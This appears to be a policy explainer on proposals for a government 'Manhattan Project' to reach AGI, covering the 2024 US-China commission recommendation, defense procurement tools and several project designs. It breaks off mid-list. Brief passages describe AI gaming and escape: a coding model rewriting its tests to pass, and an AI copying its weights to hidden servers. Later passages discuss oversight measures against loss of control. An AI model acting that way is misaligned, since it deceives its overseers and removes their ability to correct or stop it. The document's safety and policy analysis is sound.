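# Proposals for a Government Manhattan Project to Reach AGI First

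## What was the Manhattan Project, and what would one for AGI mean?

The Manhattan Project was the program in which the United States, with British and Canadian help, built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. A "Manhattan Project for AGI" is a proposed program, led or directed by government, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before a rival state, nearly always China, does. The best-known version dates from November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the wartime one. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, judges that the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed over some fifty other analogies for AI, and cites US Secretary of Energy Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

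People who use the phrase "Manhattan Project for AGI" often have quite different programs in mind. Some want a secret government laboratory, while others want little more than a large budget and a sense of urgency.

### The basic terms

AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive work. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) defines it similarly, as broad and flexible AI that is at least at human level in every cognitive domain. A chess program is not AGI, however well it plays, but a single system that could do the work of an accountant, a patent lawyer and a chemist, and then learn a fourth profession as a person would, comes much closer. The Commission's definition also required AGI to surpass the best human minds at every task.

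Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human or organization. Such a system could, for instance, design a drug in an afternoon that would take a pharmaceutical company ten years. Levin and Maas give two reasons to expect superintelligence soon after AGI. A human-level AI would have the advantages of computers, such as speed and a vast memory, and it might be able to improve its own design repeatedly, with each new version designing a better one.

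The word "superintelligence" now has a second, much looser use in Washington. In September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order applies to all executive departments and agencies, but in December Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some still write "AI". The government's term covers even spam filters, while the older sense of the word refers to something that Giella describes as still hypothetical.

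Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable AI models. Training produces a very large set of numbers called the model weights. A thief who carried a lab's weights out on a few disks could run the model on other chips without paying for the training, whereas someone who stole a bomb design would still have to build the factories to make the bomb.

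Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. It can fail in mundane ways. For example, a developer who rewards a coding model for passing tests may get a model that rewrites the tests. Loss of control is far worse. It means people can no longer correct or stop a system, perhaps because it has copied its weights to servers its operators don't know about. People in the industry also worry about this. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in late 2026 that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI with no human check.

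### The wartime project

In August 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb was conceivable and that Germany was probably working on one. Roosevelt set up a committee, but for two years the work stayed small and mostly academic. That changed in 1942, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the Department of Energy's official short history. The Army Corps of Engineers took over and in August created the Manhattan Engineer District, first headquartered in New York. In September the Army put Leslie Groves, an engineer officer who had built the Pentagon, in charge of the whole effort. Roosevelt gave final approval on December 28. The project tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August. In 1946 Congress established a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which then took over the work.

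The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) is the most useful source on the Manhattan Project's cost. It compares the project with the Moon landings and the energy research that followed the 1970s oil shocks.

| Program | Total cost (2008 dollars) | Fiscal years | Peak share of GDP | Peak share of federal spending |
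|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | $22 billion | 5 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Apollo, 1960–1973 | $98 billion | 14 | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| Energy technology, 1974–2008 | $118 billion | 35 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The bomb cost $2.2 billion at the time, about fifteen times the original estimate of $148 million. That is roughly $30 billion to $40 billion in today's money, depending on the price index. The Congressional Research Service gives 1946 as the peak year for spending, but this appears to be an error, because monthly accounts from the Atomic Energy Commission's official history show $939 million spent in 1944 and only $281 million in 1946.

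The historian Alex Wellerstein works through the project's personnel records in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). Employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, less than two years after the bomb had existed only in theory and on paper. Turnover was very high (a fifth of the construction workers at one site left every month), so the total number of workers was much larger. Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people, or roughly one American in 250, had worked on the bomb by the end of the war.

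Very few of the Manhattan Project's workers were physicists. In *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), Wellerstein breaks down the spending to the end of 1945 by site. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, took 63 percent. Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium, took 21 percent. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs and dominates most retellings, took 4 percent. Wellerstein concludes that the project was arguably more a feat of industrial production than of science. This matters for the analogy because frontier AI also depends on very expensive chips, data centers and power stations.

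Groves ran the work as a crash program, one that accepts high cost and waste to reach a single goal in the shortest time. In October 1942 he told scientists in Chicago who were hesitating over a reactor design that even wrong decisions were better than none, and that they should pursue several designs at once if no one design stood out, since time was worth more than money. He applied the same rule to uranium enrichment. Nobody knew which method would work, so the project paid for more than one and took them straight from the laboratory to full-scale factories. As a result, according to Gosling, the first big electromagnetic unit at Oak Ridge leaked, short-circuited and went back for repair in December 1943, and the first four units did not run together until the following April, four months late.

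Private companies did much of the construction and ran the plants. Stone & Webster built the electromagnetic plant, a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak operated it, and Westinghouse and General Electric supplied equipment. The chemical company DuPont took on plutonium for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, under terms that would be unusual in Silicon Valley. DuPont still resented accusations that it had profiteered in the First World War. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's own 1945 account, the company insisted on working without profit or patent rights and asked in return for the fullest possible protection against losses.

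### What the name may stand for

At least six features of this history can travel with the name.

- One fixed goal. The project existed to produce a working bomb, and a test in the desert would show whether it had.
- A deadline set by an enemy. The scientists feared a German bomb, although German researchers turned out to be little nearer to one in 1945 than when the war began.
- Unlimited priority. Within two days of taking command Groves had a higher priority rating for materials. When copper ran short, the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind its magnets.
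- Central command. One general answered for sites across the country, under a small committee drawn from the Army, the Navy and the government's civilian science office.
- Secrecy. Many workers learned what they had been making from radio reports of Hiroshima.
- State ownership of the result. The government was the only customer, and it kept the bombs and the patents.

A program can share some of these features without sharing them all. Apollo had the fixed goal, the foreign rival and the government as customer, but its work was public. Levin and Maas argue that the essential similarities between an AGI project and the Manhattan Project would be massive funding and strategic urgency. They say an AGI project would not need a remote desert site, could be spread across the country, and might take the form of covert support for private companies. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*,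 Berg and Ho (2025) describe a project that the US government starts, that pools private firms' computing power, and that spends a share of GDP comparable to the Manhattan Project or Apollo at their peaks. They leave open how secret it would be and how much it would rely on companies. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* emphasizes the Army's role in building and guarding the sites where scientists could work.

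The Genesis Mission, a federal program that joins the Department of Energy with technology companies, shows that the name "Manhattan Project" can obscure large differences. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI?* contrasts the atomic bomb, which the government owned and which was built for a war that Congress had declared, with the Genesis platform, which is built with private partners on commercial terms still to be settled. A South China Morning Post columnist is harsher, arguing that the American state has gone from owner to tenant.

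Two of the six features, a single clear goal and the government as customer, fit AGI badly however the program is designed. The Congressional Research Service found that the bomb and the Moon landing had both, while energy research had several conflicting goals and its products had to sell. AGI has a foreign rival, as the bomb and Apollo did, but it looks more like energy research on these two features, because people disagree about what would count as reaching it and most of its users would be businesses and private citizens.

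Money has also become a weaker part of the comparison. Berg and Ho calculate that the Manhattan Project's peak share of US GDP, 0.4 percent, was equivalent to about $122 billion a year in 2025. When Levin and Maas wrote in 2020, a project on that scale seemed beyond the means of private companies. By 2026, capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A government that matched the Manhattan Project's share of the economy would provide only a small part of the total investment. If a state project is to add something, it probably has to do so through the other features, namely priority, command, secrecy or ownership.

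### How far the state could go

State involvement in AI ranges from subsidy to nationalization. Subsidies, such as tax credits for chip factories or federal land for data centers, leave companies to decide what to build. Procurement makes the government a customer that can write its needs into a contract. Priority orders go further, since the Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the president to make companies fill defense orders ahead of their other business, a power that Berg and Ho compare to the wartime project's top priority rating. The next level is direction, in which officials tell a private lab what to train, whom to serve or when to release a model. Nationalization goes furthest, with the government taking ownership or operating control of the companies.

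The line between government contracting with an AI lab and directing it is already in dispute. In February 2026 the Department of War (the Pentagon) threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic change its terms of service, and eventually designated the company a supply chain risk. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, points out that it remains unclear how the Act could have applied. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that government control will grow in this way, through many separate policy levers, and that a single consolidated project is unlikely for legal, political and practical reasons. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the United States is already on that path.

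The Manhattan Project does not fit neatly on this range. The government owned what the project produced but did not nationalize DuPont or Eastman Kodak. It had no need to, because no company in 1942 had a bomb program to take over. Today's frontier AI labs already have the model weights, the staff and much of the know-how. To own AGI as it owned the bomb, the government would have to start its own program from behind, make a deal with the labs, or seize them.

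Critics commonly raise four objections to such a project. They say secrecy would shut out the independent researchers most likely to catch a dangerous mistake, and might not keep out spies, who also infiltrated the wartime project. A race would leave less time for safety testing, whereas the bomb's designers at least stopped to calculate whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Whoever controlled the finished AGI might hold more power than courts, legislatures or voters could check. And China might respond to a declared American bid for dominance by speeding up its own program or sabotaging the American one.

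## What did the US-China commission recommend in 2024, and on what evidence?

On November 19, 2024, the Commission sent Congress 32 recommendations and put an AGI program first. That recommendation is about 130 words long, and more than half of it concerns contracts and priority ratings. The evidence for it is thin. In its chapter on technology, the Commission found the United States ahead of China in most of what AI requires, and described no Chinese program to build AGI.

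### The Commission and its report

Congress created the Commission in October 2000. According to the Commission's page for its *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024), its job is to investigate how trade with China affects national security and to recommend action each year. The Republican and Democratic leaders of the House and the Senate each choose three of its twelve members, who serve two-year terms. Most members are former officials, congressional aides or China specialists. Congress doesn't have to follow the Commission's recommendations but sometimes does. Many of its 2017 proposals on foreign investment, for example, became law the following year.

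The *2024 Report to Congress* makes 32 recommendations and marks ten as the most important. To prepare it, the Commission heard 59 expert witnesses at six public hearings, and members also received classified briefings and traveled to Taiwan and Japan. One hearing covered emerging technologies, the others covered consumer goods, the Middle East, trade tools, stockpiling and China's military plans for the Pacific, and none was about AGI.

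All twelve members voted to approve the report as a whole, so the vote doesn't show unanimous support for an AGI race, though people often read it that way. A member who doubted one recommendation could still have wanted the other 31 to reach Congress.

### What the text asks for

The Commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. "Racing" implies that a rival is also pursuing AGI. "Acquiring" is harder to interpret. It could mean that the government would own the finished system, as it owned the bomb, that it would buy access from a company, or just that some American firm would build AGI first. Later in the same recommendation, the goal becomes "U.S. AGI leadership", which is a much lower bar. The Commission itself reported that the United States already led in AI models.

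The Commission's definition of AGI has a similar problem, because it requires systems to be "as good as or better than" people and also to beat the best people at everything. A model that matched competent professionals in every field, without matching the best mathematicians alive, would meet the first requirement but not the second. If a contract used this definition, the government couldn't say when the contractor had finished.

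The commission asked Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies "and others", and money to pay for them. It also asked Congress to direct the secretary of defense to give a DX rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem".

### How a DX rating works

A DX rating is the higher of two priority ratings that the US government can attach to an order under the Defense Production Act. The lower rating, DO, covers most military purchases. DX is for a short list of programs, which has included the Trident and Minuteman nuclear missiles.

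1. The secretary of defense, or the deputy secretary, decides that a program has the highest national priority.
2. A government agency or one of its contractors places an order for that program. The order carries the rating and a required delivery date.
3. The supplier has ten working days to accept or reject it, and can refuse only on limited grounds, such as a buyer who won't pay the usual price. A supplier that can't meet the date has to offer the earliest date it can.
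4. The supplier rearranges its schedule. DX orders go ahead of DO orders, and both go ahead of everyone else's. If two DX orders conflict, the one with the earlier delivery date goes first.
5. The supplier puts the same rating on its own orders for parts, so the priority travels down the supply chain.

The law protects suppliers from claims by customers whose orders they have to delay. The rating provides no funding, and the buyer still pays for the goods.

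If a lab working for the AGI program ordered 50,000 Nvidia processors after Nvidia had promised the next year's supply to cloud companies, a DX rating would move the lab's order ahead of theirs. But Nvidia designs its chips and has other companies make them. The Commission noted that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and an American priority rating has no legal force in Taiwan. The rating could therefore decide who gets Nvidia's chips, but it would do much less to increase their production.

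Power equipment is a better fit, because more of it comes from American factories. Large transformers can take years to arrive. A rated order wouldn't add to the supply, but it could move a data center ahead of an electric utility that ordered first, perhaps to replace equipment lost in a storm. The data center would open sooner, and the utility's customers would be worse off.

The Commission's wording also creates a problem, because ratings apply to orders for a particular program, while the Commission wanted them for "items" in an entire industry. If every order for AI chips had a DX rating, the rating would give the government's own contractor no advantage over Google or Meta, and all three would have the same priority as the builders of nuclear missiles.

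### How multiyear contracting works

Congress normally provides money one year at a time, and agencies tend to buy the same way. A one-year contract may include options for later years, but the government is free not to use them, so a company can't safely build a factory that depends on those later orders.

Under a multiyear contract, the government commits to buying goods for several years, usually up to five. Congress still provides the money each year. If it stops, the government pays a cancellation charge, up to a ceiling set in the contract, to help the supplier recover what it spent on tooling and materials. The Pentagon buys submarines and fighter jets this way.

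Five years of guaranteed orders might justify a second production line for a transformer maker. This is the main difference from a DX rating, which changes which customers are served first but doesn't increase supply. The same reasoning applies less strongly to chips, because the large cloud companies already buy enormous quantities and plan years ahead, so chipmakers may not need a government promise to believe that demand will last.

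Existing law would make such contracts hard to use for AGI. Before the Pentagon signs one, it has to show that its needs will stay fairly constant, that the design is stable and that the technical risks aren't excessive. A submarine can meet those tests, but an AGI system probably can't, because nobody has built one and manufacturers replace the chips it would run on every year or two. This may be why the Commission asked for "broad" authority, although it didn't say which of the usual conditions Congress should drop.

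### What the recommendation leaves out

The Commission didn't specify a budget, lead agency, site or deadline. It also didn't say who would own the AGI, who could use it or how the builders would protect the model weights from theft. It clearly asked for only two of the original Manhattan Project's main features, a race against an enemy and priority over other buyers.

The Commission described the AGI program in two bullet points. Short recommendations to Congress often leave details for later, so some missing detail is normal, but the Commission was much more precise elsewhere in the same list. It wanted an intelligence assessment of China's war preparations within 180 days and specified the topics it should cover. It also described the staff, duties and powers of a proposed office for outbound investment. The AGI program would probably have cost far more than either.

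Neither the ten key recommendations nor the others in the technology chapter mention AI safety. They set no conditions on testing, don't require developers to show they can control the system, and include no point at which work must pause for checks.

Mike Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the program to his colleagues, explained some of these gaps in an interview for Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He said that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies, and that the Commission had more or less left the details to the executive branch. He added that Apollo and the Manhattan Project had also been contracts with industry. Companies did do much of the wartime work, but we can't tell from Kuiken's comparison whether the government would own an AGI.

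### What the technology chapter found

The recommendation opens a long chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), where a reader would expect to find the case for it. The chapter's roughly 27 pages on AI cover chips, cloud computing, models, data, researchers and military uses in some detail, but they don't discuss AGI, a term that appears only in the recommendation.

Here is how the Commission compared the two countries.

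| Part of the AI competition | What the Commission reported in 2024 | Who was ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Chinese firms about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips | United States and allies |
| Cloud computing | Three US companies had 67% of the world market; China's three largest had about 8% | United States |
| AI models | Chinese firms at least one year behind, or two by the estimate of Alibaba's chairman | United States |
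| Data | China had more data on behavior and public spaces; US data were better in quality and more diverse | Mixed |
| Elite AI researchers (2022) | 57% worked in the United States and 12% in China | United States, by a shrinking margin |

Some of the Commission's other evidence supports the view that China was catching up, which is a reason for concern even if one doubts that it was trying to build AGI. China's share of elite researchers had been under 3 percent in 2019. By June 2024, some analysts thought two Chinese models were about as good as OpenAI's GPT-4. Huawei was building its own chips and software to replace Nvidia's.

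The Commission also had good evidence that the Chinese state cared about AI. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. By one estimate, state-led investment in semiconductors had passed $150 billion since 2014. Another program was moving data centers to western provinces, where power is cheap. As a precedent, the Commission pointed to Project 596, the crash program that produced China's first atomic bomb in 1964.

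None of this shows a race for AGI. Chips and data centers serve phones, factories and online shopping as well as frontier AI, so a government might pay for them with no interest in AGI. The military evidence is even narrower. The Commission cited a study of almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from 2020, of which 119 involved AI. The largest group of AI contracts was for autonomous vehicles, followed by intelligence and surveillance. The Commission warned that these figures were old and covered only public contracts.

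In some respects, the chapter describes nearly the opposite of a Manhattan Project. Around 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models, and the head of Baidu, one of the largest, complained that there were too many and that they were wasting computing power. Regulators required companies to prepare thousands of questions that their chatbots would refuse to answer, about half of them related to political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A government rushing to reach AGI could have pooled the companies' chips and relaxed these rules. The chapter gives no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project, though one may have existed in secret.

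### Lovely's criticism

The journalist Garrison Lovely made this point in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published the day the report came out. He questioned commissioner Jacob Helberg's statement, in a Reuters story also carried by ThePrint, that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely searched the report for supporting evidence and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the recommendations. He said he wasn't claiming that China had no AGI program, but he asked why, if the commissioners had solid evidence of one, they had left it out.

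Lovely made several other criticisms, and they vary in strength.

- He argued that China's 2017 plan reads like ordinary industrial policy. It aimed for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, or about $190 billion in 2024 dollars, not far above the $155 billion that market analysts were forecasting for China anyway. This is useful for interpreting the plan, but the plan came out five years before ChatGPT. It can't tell us much about what Chinese leaders wanted in 2024.
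- He found basic technical mistakes. The Commission referred to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3", called OpenAI a "closed model" when it is a company, and wrote that generative AI models "transmit algorithms into text". These errors are embarrassing in a document meant to guide AI policy. They don't show that the Commission was wrong about China.
- He objected to the same muddle in the definition of AGI.
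- He wrote that the Commission was calling for a militarized race to superintelligent AI with no plan for controlling it. The text of the recommendation bears him out on the missing plan. "Militarized" is more debatable, since the program would use a defense priority system but Congress could have given it to a civilian agency.

Lovely compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians claimed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and intelligence later showed it had only a handful. The comparison fits in that a claim about a rival's program was again given more weight than the evidence justified. It fits less well in that the Commission openly reported that the United States was ahead.

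The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied to Lovely by asking what the United States would do with its lead if it reached AGI a year before China. It could sabotage Chinese labs, threaten war, sell China a license, or simply enjoy the economic growth until China caught up. Gwern thought that anyone who proposed a race should have an answer, but the Commission didn't offer one.

### How the commissioners defended it

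Helberg gave the simplest defense, arguing that China was racing and the United States had to take that seriously. At the time he also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the US military. Asked how a public-private partnership could help, he suggested faster permits for data centers. The idea is sensible, but the recommendation doesn't include it, and Congress could speed up permits without a Manhattan Project.

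Kuiken's argument was better, because it didn't depend on knowing what China was doing. He told Axios that he had asked his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. The advice looked timely, because the interview took place in February 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that startled Silicon Valley.

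This is a reasonable case for caution. When a mistake would do great harm, it can make sense to prepare for a threat before there is proof of it, and the scientists who feared a German bomb reasoned in much the same way. But if a lack of evidence is itself a reason to race, then no discovery about China could ever be a reason to slow down. The argument also supports cheaper responses, most obviously better intelligence on Chinese labs, at least as well as it supports a crash program.

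The commissioners received classified briefings, so they may have had secret evidence of a Chinese AGI program. But Kuiken rested the case on the danger of being surprised, which someone who had seen proof of such a program probably would not do. On the public record, the claim that China was racing to AGI in 2024 was an assumption. Chan (2026), a China scholar at the Brookings Institution, later told a House committee that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers.

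When Kuiken was asked about humans losing control of the system, he said there were "definitely risks along the way" and that he would rather see the American government have AGI than the Chinese government. That preference, which many people would share, doesn't answer the question, because if humans lost control, it would matter much less which government had paid for the system. His fellow commissioner Randall Schriver, when asked about regulation, said that complacency worried him more.

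### What happened to the idea

Congress had not taken up the proposal when Kuiken and Schriver spoke to Axios. It was busy with a large budget bill, and the commissioners were still presenting their report to lawmakers and officials. The bill became law in July 2025 and included a version of the Commission's second recommendation, ending the duty-free entry of small packages, but it did not create an AGI program. The Genesis Mission, the best-known federal effort to borrow the Manhattan Project's name, came from the executive branch.

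The Commission's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) contained 28 recommendations, ten of them marked as most important. None of those ten publicly called for an AGI program, though eight of the twelve members who had approved the 2024 report were still serving when the new one was published. Helberg was not among the eight. One of the ten recommendations is classified, however, and concerns "advanced technology competition" with China. It could contain a new version of the idea, so the Commission may not have dropped it.

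The 2025 recommendation on AI chips aimed instead to slow China down. The Commission wanted to end foreign sales of the most advanced exportable chips and let foreign customers use them only through the cloud, where American companies could check who was renting them.

The Commission's national goal was now in quantum computing, which uses the physics of very small particles to solve certain problems much faster. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) reported that the Commission called for a sweeping effort to stay ahead. Its "Quantum First" plan had a 2030 deadline and three areas of focus, including code-breaking, and the Commission also proposed a new institute for quantum software. The AGI recommendation had nothing so concrete. The Commission wrote that it "presumes" China is racing to build a quantum computer able to break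 codes, and is probably hiding its best work. This repeats Kuiken's argument about surprise, but the Commission now acknowledged that it was making an assumption.

By 2026 the Commission was paying more attention to how China uses AI. *Two Loops* (2026), a staff paper from March, still cited the 2024 definition of AGI, but it argued that Chinese factories running freely available models would generate industrial data that American companies couldn't get. It added that neither limiting China's computing power nor winning a race to AGI would necessarily prevent that. In August, Kuiken called a national data strategy the Commission's most important recommendation, according to *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), the Chinese news site 观察者网's account of a Reuters interview.

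The Commission published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) on November 18. Its chair, Schriver, and vice chair, Kuiken, had both defended the AGI program in 2025. The report has 30 recommendations, ten of them key, and Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) gave the report's main subjects as AI, chips and data security. One chapter covers China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology "from wafer to weights", and another covers China's use of data. AGI is not on the Commission's published list of topics, but one of the 30 recommendations could still revive the program.

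## What other national AGI projects have been proposed?

The Commission left open who would own the AGI, who would run the program and where the work would happen. Other writers have answered these questions in more detail, and supporters of a national AGI project may agree on very little. One design would move a few hundred researchers to a guarded site, while another would send advisers to help small businesses use AI. Some writers want a project, and others expect the government to take more control but offer no view on whether it should.

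### A single merged project

The best-known design is older than the Commission's and comes from *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had fired. In one of the essays, *IV. The Project*, he predicted that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. It's fair to count him as a supporter because, although he wrote that his main claim was descriptive, he also called the project the only sane option and said that an early start would be better than a late one.

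He expects officials to do little until something frightens them, such as an AI system that helps a novice build a biological weapon, or proof that Chinese spies are inside the labs. His precedent is March 2020, when Congress went from ignoring Covid to spending more than a tenth of GDP within weeks. But merging rival companies is much harder than sending out money, and he says little about how the government would do it.

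Aschenbrenner imagines a joint venture between the AI labs, the large cloud companies and the government, perhaps built on defense contracts like those the Pentagon has with Boeing. The military wouldn't need to own the labs, which would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). The core researchers would work in a SCIF, a room built to keep classified information from leaking, and would accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. The computers would be in the United States and could cost a trillion dollars.

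Aschenbrenner's proposal differs most from the wartime model in its oversight. The vice president and most of Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner wants Congress to approve the funding and suggests that the Senate confirm the senior officials.

Under his plan, Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries would help build superintelligence through an agreement like the 1943 Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it without each other's consent. Other countries, including dictatorships, would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would use superintelligence to attack them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on dangerous uses of AI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively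 favors a project that is international from the start.

Once the danger had passed, the government would keep the military uses and companies would sell the civilian ones. Aschenbrenner points out that Boeing built bombers with the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner.

He argues that the government should be in charge because a startup can't protect its model weights from Chinese intelligence, and because no chief executive should personally command the most powerful weapon in the world. He also argues that competing labs would find it hard to slow down for safety, while a merged project could give up some of its lead to do more testing. These are serious points, but he postpones the question of how his own project would be governed, even though part of his case against the labs is that their special governance arrangements failed the first time they were tested. He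 admits that almost nobody has worked out what the project's chain of command should be.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how to make a centralized government AGI project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether the government should create one. Her main proposal is a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress. The project would need the board's approval to train a new model or to give an existing one wider permissions. Junior technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and staff who disagreed with a decision could dissent formally and anonymously through a representative.

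She also wants a fast way to pass warnings upward, modeled on CRITIC, a system that US agencies have used since 1959 for their most urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time this intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A warning that an AI system was copying itself to computers outside its facility would presumably need to travel at least as fast.

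Hastings-Woodhouse describes a way for the government to create a monopoly without buying any companies. The Defense Production Act, read literally, lets the president control the distribution of essential materials, so the government might take enough chips to prevent anyone else from training a frontier model. It's unclear whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts.

Her project would also plan from the start for what happens after AGI. She wants the United States to use its advantage without violence, leave its rivals their sovereignty and avoid provoking retaliation. She concedes that this may be impossible, in which case the project should put diplomacy first, which is a clearer condition for stopping than most supporters of a race give.

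### What a secure project would need

Much of the practical detail comes from *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), by the founders of Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists for the report, including special forces operators, lab researchers, data center builders and constitutional lawyers. They took the operators to a working data center and asked them how they would attack it.

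The brothers think the government may need a project soon, and they want much of the security work to start whether or not it launches one. They say they don't want to get stuck debating how to set up a project, but their proposal still implies a fairly definite design.

The Department of Energy would supervise the project because it has experience with supercomputers, large infrastructure and nuclear security. The frontier labs would do the technical work in a public-private partnership, because most of the specialists the brothers asked, including some inside the government, thought the department would manage daily operations badly. Officials would closely monitor security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

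The work would need a new data center, far from any city, that used about as much power as a nuclear reactor produces. Several teams were studying whether an existing data center could be made secure enough, and their early answer was no. One reason is that computers give off faint electromagnetic signals that spies can read from outside, so the servers have to stand well away from the walls.

Everyone the brothers spoke to agreed that such a site would use too much energy to hide. Spreading the computers across several states wouldn't solve the problem, since spies could attack the links between them. In the 1940s, by contrast, the Army kept Oak Ridge off public maps. China would know from the start that the project existed, so secrecy could protect only the work inside.

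A national AGI project would cost too much for the government to fund alone. Harris and Harris note that the largest cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost 20 percent of the federal government's discretionary budget. Such spending has grown a great deal since, which strengthens the point. In their plan, private investors would keep paying for more capable models and receive profits from any that the project could safely sell. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling AI, which investors have little reason to fund.

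The project would also include offensive action against China. The brothers want the United States to delay China's progress first, then secure its own labs, and only then push ahead toward superintelligence, because they think anything an insecure American lab discovers may reach China before it reaches the Pentagon. They blacked out most of the details of how the United States would delay China. They accept that doing so could lead to escalation but think private companies racing toward superintelligence would provoke China anyway.

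Harris and Harris describe several ways in which the project could fail.

- Saboteurs could shut it down cheaply. One operator described an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 that would disable a $2 billion data center. The center's own head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. Simple additions to the building would block the cheapest versions of the attack.
- The equipment could arrive already compromised. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70 percent of the world's supply of a small chip that monitors servers and keeps running when they are switched off. Chinese factories make many of the electrical parts. Moving that production to America would take years.
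- An attack on the building could lead to theft of the model. If saboteurs destroyed the secure site, the project would have to stop work or move it somewhere less secure.
- The builders could lose control of the AI. Under pressure to beat China, they might patch over a warning sign without understanding it. The brothers want a full-time official for AI control who reports directly to the project's leaders, and legal protection for whistleblowers.
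- The people in charge could abuse their power. A working superintelligence might answer to only a handful of people, so the rules on who must approve a major decision have to exist before anyone needs them.

Some of this is hard to weigh because most of the sources are anonymous, outsiders can't check the blacked-out passages, and special forces operators who tour a building will usually find a way to destroy it. The argument about timing is easier to check. Electrical transformers and new data centers take years to order and build, so a government that waited for a crisis would probably have to use insecure data centers.

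Allies have a small part in this design. The US would share the benefits with them, partly to keep them on its side. The brothers rule out cooperation with China until technology can verify that China is keeping its promises. They also want to keep the option not to build superintelligence if it looks uncontrollable.

### Several projects at once

The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a memo to the president from a Washington think tank, recommends several "moonshot" programs in parallel, whereas a merger would rely on one team. Groves likewise pursued several methods of uranium enrichment at once during the Manhattan Project.

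The think tank argues that AGI doesn't depend on hardware alone, so the country could afford more than one attempt. That is plausible if most of the programs are small teams testing unusual ideas, but very hard to believe, given the figures from Harris and Harris, if each one has to train a frontier model.

One proposed program would put a large computing cluster on a military base in the Washington region. The location would give officials easy access to the AGI, while military engineers and quick permits would speed up construction. A general would lead the work under the president's AI adviser, as in Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 program that hurried Covid vaccines into production. CSIS also mentions proposals to put public-private data centers on Army bases, and the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* criticizes the government for having nobody coordinate the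 race to AGI.

The Special Competitive Studies Project also wants a six-month steering committee that reports to the president, and a national bank that lends to AI infrastructure projects and buys stakes in them. The National Security Council would prepare options to destroy, disrupt or delay hostile AGI systems. The memo doesn't settle who would own the AGI, but near the end it lists "The Nationalization Issue" as something for the government to clarify.

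The memo gives more evidence about China than the Commission's report does. It names two research institutes, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, as national programs that openly aim for AGI. The institutes are evidence of ambition, but they fall well short of a crash program.

### An open program

*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) argues that if the United States starts a huge AGI project, it should follow the model of the Apollo program rather than the wartime Manhattan Project, with civilians in charge and the work done in public. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, so neither is an obvious opponent of national security programs.

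Their program would have seven aims:

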